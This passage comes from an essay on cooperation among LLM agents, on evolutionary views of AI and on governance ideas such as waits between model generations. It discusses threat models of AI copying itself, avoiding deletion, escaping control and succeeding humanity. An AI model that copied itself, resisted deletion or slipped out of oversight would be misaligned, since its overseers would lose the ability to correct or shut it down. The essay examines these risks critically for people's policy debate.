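Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game with 12 agents that each began with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of the agents could give away some of their units, and each recipient got twice what its donor gave. The roles alternated for 12 rounds. Donors learned how recipients had treated others, but the pairings prevented agents from repaying a partner directly. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives away half of what they have, they finish with about 390 on average. In any one round, though, an agent does better by giving nothing.

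After each game, the richest six agents survived, and six new ones wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continued for ten generations. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did best, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Only the Claude groups improved when agents could spend resources to punish others. Claude agents had developed increasingly elaborate ways to penalise free riders, including checks on how a recipient's own partners had behaved. But results for the same model could vary considerably between runs.

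These models are now old, and newer ones do not rank in the same order. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested two Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative.

The test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Zúñiga Bolívar asked each model to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12. Those with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and this continued until only one type remained.

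The table shows how often the aggressive type took over across the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The "chance" column gives the result expected if scores made no difference.

| Starting population | Errors | Chance | Aggressive type took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third aggressive | None | 33% | 2–27% of runs |
| One third aggressive | 10% of moves | 33% | 14–40% |
| Two thirds aggressive | None | 67% | 12–65% |
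| Two thirds aggressive | 10% of moves | 67% | 52–77% |

Without errors, aggressive strategies always did worse than chance. With Claude's basic prompt, for example, cooperative strategies scored about 3 points a round against each other, while aggressive ones scored about 1.9 against cooperators, who retaliated. Random errors removed much of the cooperators' advantage, probably because players punished mistakes as if they were betrayals.

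Zúñiga Bolívar told the models which attitude to adopt, so the results show how well the strategies perform, not which ones the models would choose. When the models criticised and rewrote their own strategies, aggressive ones also became more competitive. Claude's aggressive strategies went from earning 61% as much as cooperative ones to earning 91% as much. More careful reasoning may therefore help free riders as well as cooperators.

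Language models can also behave differently from what selection would favour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five language models, taken together, cooperated more as the stakes rose. In a standard evolutionary model of the same game, higher stakes led to more defection. Agents that people have trained to cooperate might therefore do so only while people choose which agents to copy.

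Rules make a large difference to cooperation among AI agents. *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways to support cooperation in mixed groups of models. One reputation system raised the groups' gains from 7% to 23% of the best possible result, while contracts between agents raised them to 80%. When the more successful models then became more common, agents cooperated 90–100% of the time. This fits Stewart's claim that management makes cooperation advantageous, but the researchers supplied the contracts, so the agents did not have to evolve a manager.

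Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a study in which Willis and colleagues looked at hundreds of agents and found that newer models made outcomes worse for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that agents that cooperate in repeated games do so less when their partners are of different kinds.

None of these experiments produced a new unit. The researchers did all the copying, and the groups did not reproduce as groups.

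### What would show that a transition had begun?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would check for five properties, most of which some AI systems already have.

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| It can create copies of itself | Models copying themselves to other computers in experiments |
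| Changes persist and pass to later versions | Saved memories, instructions, tools and adapters |
| New variants arise | Further training, merging, or an agent rewriting its own instructions |
| Some variants do better than others | Tests, user preferences, or success at avoiding deletion |
| It can act on the outside world | Web browsers, cloud computers and robots |

The properties are more worrying when they occur together in one system and people do not decide which variants get copied. The clearest sign of an ecosystem scenario would be a family tree of AI agents in which certain inherited changes kept becoming more common over many generations without anyone selecting them. One escaped copy, or even a thousand identical ones, would not show this.

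Even such a family tree would show only that AI had become a separate evolving population. To show that people and AI were evolving as a unit, biologists would need to find that whole combinations of people and AI had descendants, and that these resembled their parents more than they resembled other combinations. Companies would be a good place to look. Suppose someone copied a company's AI system to a new company in another city, with an entirely different staff. If the new company resembled the old one more than it resembled its local competitors, the combination would have passed on its organisation. If such companies then displaced others because of what they had inherited, selection would be acting on the combination.

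This would still not be a complete fusion, because the employees could have children without the company, so the result would resemble a state more than a body.

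## Planning for advanced AI when the long run cannot be predicted

Stewart and Kauffman disagree about whether anyone can foresee where evolution is heading, but both draw practical advice from their views, as do Wright, the AI researcher Richard Sutton, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. Their advice ranges from building a global government to resisting central control of AI. Much of it does not follow from their beliefs about the distant future, and some of it would be sensible even if those beliefs were wrong.

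### Following the trend

Stewart thinks people should work out where humanity stands on the path from molecules to cells to societies, and then deliberately take the next step. That step would be a system of global governance that rewards nations for cooperating and stops them from free riding. It would restrict citizens as little as possible, and limits on its powers would prevent it from exploiting them.

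He considers it a matter of logic that humanity must align itself with the trend if it wants to survive indefinitely, just as people must avoid swallowing poison if they want to stay alive. But we know that poison kills because many people have swallowed it, whereas nobody has seen another planet reach this stage. The trend also comes from groups that had rivals, and a global organisation would have none.

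Stewart's better argument does not depend on the trend. Nuclear war and global warming threaten every nation, and each nation gains if others take on the burden of preventing them. Wright argues for international cooperation on AI in much the same way. The argument requires only that some dangers cross borders, which they already do. A small example of such cooperation is the hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful whether or not nations ever join into something larger. Anthropic's chief executive applauds this White House initiative in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

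### Sutton's case against central control

Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, argues in *The future of AI* that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid central control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* lists his examples of such control. For people, they include controls on speech, tariffs and economic sanctions. For AI, they include calls for a pause, limits on computing power and attempts to align AI with people's goals. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals act to their mutual benefit.

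His main worry, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), is that central authorities will take too much power and abuse it, or slow everything down. Stewart and Wright share the first part of this worry. But the worry is at least as good a reason to limit authority as to have none, and most countries already limit their governments through courts and elections.

Sutton also expects AI to take over from humanity. Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* contains his argument:

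1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable, though it could go well or badly. His first premise is true today, but people could change it. If they follow his advice and learn to cooperate as well as he hopes, they might also agree to delay superintelligence or set conditions on it, which would make succession less inevitable. He also says change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with a change that nobody can refuse.

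Sutton suggests treating some AI systems as citizens rather than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a discussion in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google supported Sutton by saying that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is wrong if we count other species, because people wiped out the dodo and many other animals, often without intending to. The comparison with citizens also supports some enforcement, because citizens live under laws.

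### One centre or many?

Kauffman recommends humility, restraint and "polycentric" governance, meaning many overlapping centres of decision. He reasons that if nobody can list what will arise, control will always be partial, and a plan that is ideal for today's world will fit tomorrow's badly. By contrast, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that the reproduction of AI systems must stay under "absolute and complete" central human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

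Whether many independent centres are safer than a single authority depends on how far the harm from a mistake can spread. Suppose ten independent centres each have a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and a single authority would have the same chance. If each centre's mistake harms only the people under it, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, compared with a 10% chance that a single authority fails everyone. But if any one mistake harms the whole world, the chance of disaster with ten centres is 65%.

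Kauffman's advice therefore holds for schools, farming and most uses of AI, where people can learn from a neighbour's failure, but not for programs that could copy themselves across borders. A single rule for self-copying AI and many centres for everything else would be consistent with both views.

However, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's own premises seem to imply that people should not create AI that can reproduce and evolve at all. They say that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that help AI escape it, and no human institution is perfect.

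Rana and Singh offer a more practical version, and inspectors could check all of its requirements now. Developers would keep records of each system's descent, including its instructions, memories and adapters. They would not let AI acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. They would be able to revoke every variant and would test in advance that they could shut the system down.

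Müller and colleagues also argue that when societal collapse is possible, we should prepare for the worst outcome that any expert considers possible. This rule doesn't tell us what to do when every option has a terrible worst case. Strong central control, for example, could make a permanent global dictatorship more likely, which is also a very bad outcome that some experts take seriously.

Their comparison with COVID-19 is more convincing. Scientists already knew how an animal virus could reach people, and stricter regulation could have made this less likely even though nobody could have predicted which virus it would be. Governments can likewise restrict self-copying AI without predicting what it would do. Boudry thinks the danger is further off, but agrees in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that much depends on who controls AI reproduction.

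### Does large-scale cooperation need enforcement?

Sutton thinks central control would stifle cooperation, while Stewart thinks complex cooperation always depends on some form of control. In Stewart's view, cooperation that looks spontaneous depends on control spread among the members, and this control is just as coercive as control from above. But whether cooperation needs enforcement is a separate question from whether the enforcement has to be central.

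In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a fishing community in Alanya, Turkey, that was studied by the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. Each licensed fisher drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Sutton could cite this as cooperation without a central authority, though Stewart could reply that it still needed enforcement.

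Some cooperation doesn't need control. Cells in a clone help one another because they share genes, and two players who pay into a pot that is tripled and split equally each gain by paying. Stewart's claim that cooperation always needs control is therefore too strong, unless he counts anything that makes cooperation worthwhile as control.

Sutton agrees with Stewart more than his slogans suggest. He says that people who grow up where it is not rational to cooperate will not cooperate, and he wants AI to live in a world where cooperation is the natural choice. He also admits that humans are often bad at cooperating. Where people can gain by free riding, something has to make cooperation the rational choice, and that is what Stewart means by management.

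Members of a group can often do this for themselves if they meet repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma that Zúñiga Bolívar used, a player who betrays a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round, but loses 2 in every later round if the partner never cooperates again. Cooperation therefore earns more points if the players expect more than one further round on average.

In a race to build advanced AI, the losers will have no chance to punish a broken promise if the winner gains a lasting lead. Violations are also easier to hide than in a fishery, because fishers can see a boat in the wrong place, but AI rivals cannot see what a distant data centre is training.

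Technology might help with both problems, but it could also make cheating easier. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament, in which entrants wrote inspection software that looked sound to experts but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

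Assadi also mentions a proposal for countries to deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. This would make promises more credible without a world government, although someone would still have to hold the money and decide who had cheated. The case for a central enforcer is strongest where a single hidden violation could do irreversible harm to everyone.

### Futures that nobody chooses

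Assadi warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming populations grew and tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread across most of the world even though early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, and most people would probably not have chosen that result.

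Something similar could happen with digital minds that people can copy and modify. Competition would favour those that worked hardest, and the population's goals could gradually change. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such minds might stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

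- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
- States or other groups could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could before farmers had the ships to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

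P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections are absent. Assadi does not put numbers on them. If they were 70%, 60% and 50%, the result would be 21%. A 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first would lower this to 19%. To get the result below 1%, we would have to be more than 99% sure that at least one of the three will exist.

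The weakest assumption is that competition always wins when nothing stops it. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them money. Assadi answers that today's wealth and rapid technological change may have weakened competition only temporarily, which is possible but can't be tested yet. If competition wins only half the time, the 21% falls to about 10%.

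The argument is a good reason to worry about competition, but we cannot use it to choose a remedy. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a global totalitarian state would be unusually stable because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be a more promising aim, but adds that if competition is so powerful, trying to stop it may achieve little. The argument also weakens Sutton's case, because people who reject central control and fail to cooperate in any other way may have less say over the future than before.

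### The value of keeping options open

People who cannot predict the long run can still try to avoid decisions that they cannot undo. Suppose an irreversible choice will yield either 100 or −100 with equal chance. Its expected value is 0. Waiting costs 10 but reveals which result the choice would bring, so we can go ahead in the good case and refuse in the bad one. The expected value of waiting is then

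0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40

This benefit depends on learning something useful and on still being able to decide afterwards. In the table, choosing immediately is always worth 0.

| What happens during the wait | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|
| We learn the result for certain | 40 |
| We run a test that is right 75% of the time | 15 |
| We run a test that is right 60% of the time | 0 |
| We would learn the result, but there is a 50% chance that a rival chooses first | 15 |
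| The same, but the rival is careless and has only a 30% chance of the good result | −5 |

In the last row, gambling immediately is better than waiting. If two developers each think the other is careless, both can reason this way, and both will then hurry. If they could trust each other to wait, waiting would again be worth 40. Keeping options open can therefore depend on the kind of cooperation that Stewart, Wright and Sutton debate.

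The calculation also fails if nobody can list the possible outcomes, because we then have no numbers to put into it. Testers may use the delay to look for the dangers they have thought of and miss the one that matters. Part of the argument still holds, because if we can reverse a decision, we can respond to surprises we could not have named in advance. This is probably the best reason for Kauffman's restraint.

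But waiting can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, some people will die because of a delay.

A choice people make to control the future might be the hardest to reverse. Assadi explains that advanced AI systems could preserve a set of values indefinitely, because they don't have to age and people could reset them if their goals drifted. This could protect humanity from a future shaped by evolution, but it could also make one generation's mistakes permanent.

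### Cluelessness and unawareness

Some philosophers doubt that we can even judge whether waiting is good overall. If we care about all the consequences of an action, we have to include those centuries away, which could be much larger than any we can foresee. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form of this problem from a complex one.

The simple form arises with everyday actions. If you help someone across the road, you may delay a driver, which could change when that driver's children are conceived and so who is born. One of their descendants might be a tyrant. But the same could happen if you do not help, and you have no reason to think a tyrant more likely in one case than the other. Greaves argues that such possibilities cancel out, so you can act on the benefit you foresee.

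In the complex form, we have reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions, and no obvious way to weigh them. Preventing deaths from malaria, for example, may change the size of future populations, which could be good or bad. Similarly, slowing AI could give researchers time to prevent a disaster, or give the lead to a less careful developer. These effects have different causes, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

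Suppose slowing AI has a foreseeable benefit of 5 and a long-run effect of either 100 or −100. If our evidence fits any probability of the good effect from 40% to 60%, the expected total could be anywhere from −15 to 25. Doubling the foreseeable benefit shifts the range to −10 to 30, so we still cannot tell whether to slow AI.

This example assumes that we at least know the possible effects. In *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we have never thought of many of them and can describe others only vaguely, such as "AI takes over". DiGiovanni concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good for everyone, including all future generations, usually has no reason to prefer one action to another. The argument resembles Kauffman's, but it concerns what people have thought of so far, so it could hold even if evolution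 followed laws.

Policies that change who controls a powerful technology probably have systematic effects, even if we cannot tell whether these are good. This is a reason to doubt the reply that the unknown effects cancel out, as they do when we help someone across the road. That reply would be reasonable if we knew nothing at all about the effects.

Another reply is that we should use our best guess because we have to act, but having to act does not make the guess any better. In the example, the evidence does not favour a guess of 45% or one of 55%. Someone who guesses 45% gets an expected total of −5 and should oppose slowing AI, while someone who guesses 55% gets 15 and should support it.

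A third reply is to keep our options open and leave the question to people who will know more. We would not need a list of outcomes to do this, but waiting also has consequences that nobody has thought of, so this reply has the same problem.

The most practical reply is to pursue a more limited goal than improving the whole future. A government that wants to protect its citizens over the next 30 years has good reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, whatever effect this has in the year 3000. DiGiovanni's argument does not count against that goal, because it applies to people who try to weigh all consequences impartially. However, the government cannot then claim to know that its policy makes the long-run future better.

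### Waiting between model generations

In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws for AI companies that include a way to plan in steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main passage. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait is meant to prevent AI models from each building the next while no human understands what is happening.

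To follow this rule, people have to judge whether the newest model is safe enough to help make the next one, but they don't have to predict what AI will be like in 2050.

Anthropic will try a voluntary version with a wait of 14 days. It has also delayed a training run by six weeks, the news that gave Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, a headline. Lifland used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain:

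| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

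Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's plan for slowing AI development hopelessly inadequate. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the plan to slowing down to 50. After reading the details, Häggström changed the 50 to 85, and thinks the driver should stop the car.

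Whether slowing AI development is enough depends on how well tests reveal danger before it is too late, much as a safe driving speed depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 30 metres ahead can stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 85, and for one who can see only one metre, all three speeds are far too fast. Similarly, a longer wait in AI development helps if it gives testers time to find problems, but it does little if they do not know how to look for them.

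A fixed waiting period also becomes less useful as progress speeds up. In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as it had from 2022 until then. At that rate, 60 days bring as much improvement on this measure as 14 months did before. Regulators could instead limit how much a model may improve before the next review, but they would need a measure of improvement they trusted.

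Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants developers to pause AI research soon while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, developers would resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

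Both are planning in steps. They disagree mainly about how long the safety research will take and whether China would agree to slow down. Negotiations could provide evidence about China's willingness fairly soon.

Another question is who should decide when a wait is long enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's proposed law partly meets this objection because a government agency could extend the wait, but Anthropic's 14-day experiment does not, because the company can end it at any time.

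### Plans that need only short-range forecasts

The plans differ in how far ahead people have to see.

| Plan | What people have to predict |
|---|---|
| Ban the release of self-copying AI | Whether current or upcoming systems could copy themselves and change |
| Wait between model generations | What the newest model could do in the next few months |
| Set up a hotline for AI incidents | That an accident or attack could cross borders |
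| Build a world government because evolution leads there | That larger organisations will keep succeeding without rivals |
| Accept that AI will succeed humanity | Who will hold power after superintelligence |
| Build a world government to stop competition from deciding the future | How strong competition will be for centuries |

The first three need only short-range forecasts. Such forecasts can also be badly wrong. For example, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad years before most forecasters expected. But people discover these errors within months or a few years, and can then change the plan. If Stewart or Sutton is wrong about the distant future, we may find out only after acting on their advice.

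Planning in steps has a weakness, because small risks can add up to a large one. If each new generation of AI brings a 5% chance of catastrophe, each step may look acceptable, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 generations is 64%. To keep the total below 5%, the average risk per generation would have to be about a quarter of 1%. Regulators who approve one model at a time therefore also need a limit on the total risk, which they can set without knowing what the twentieth generation will be like.
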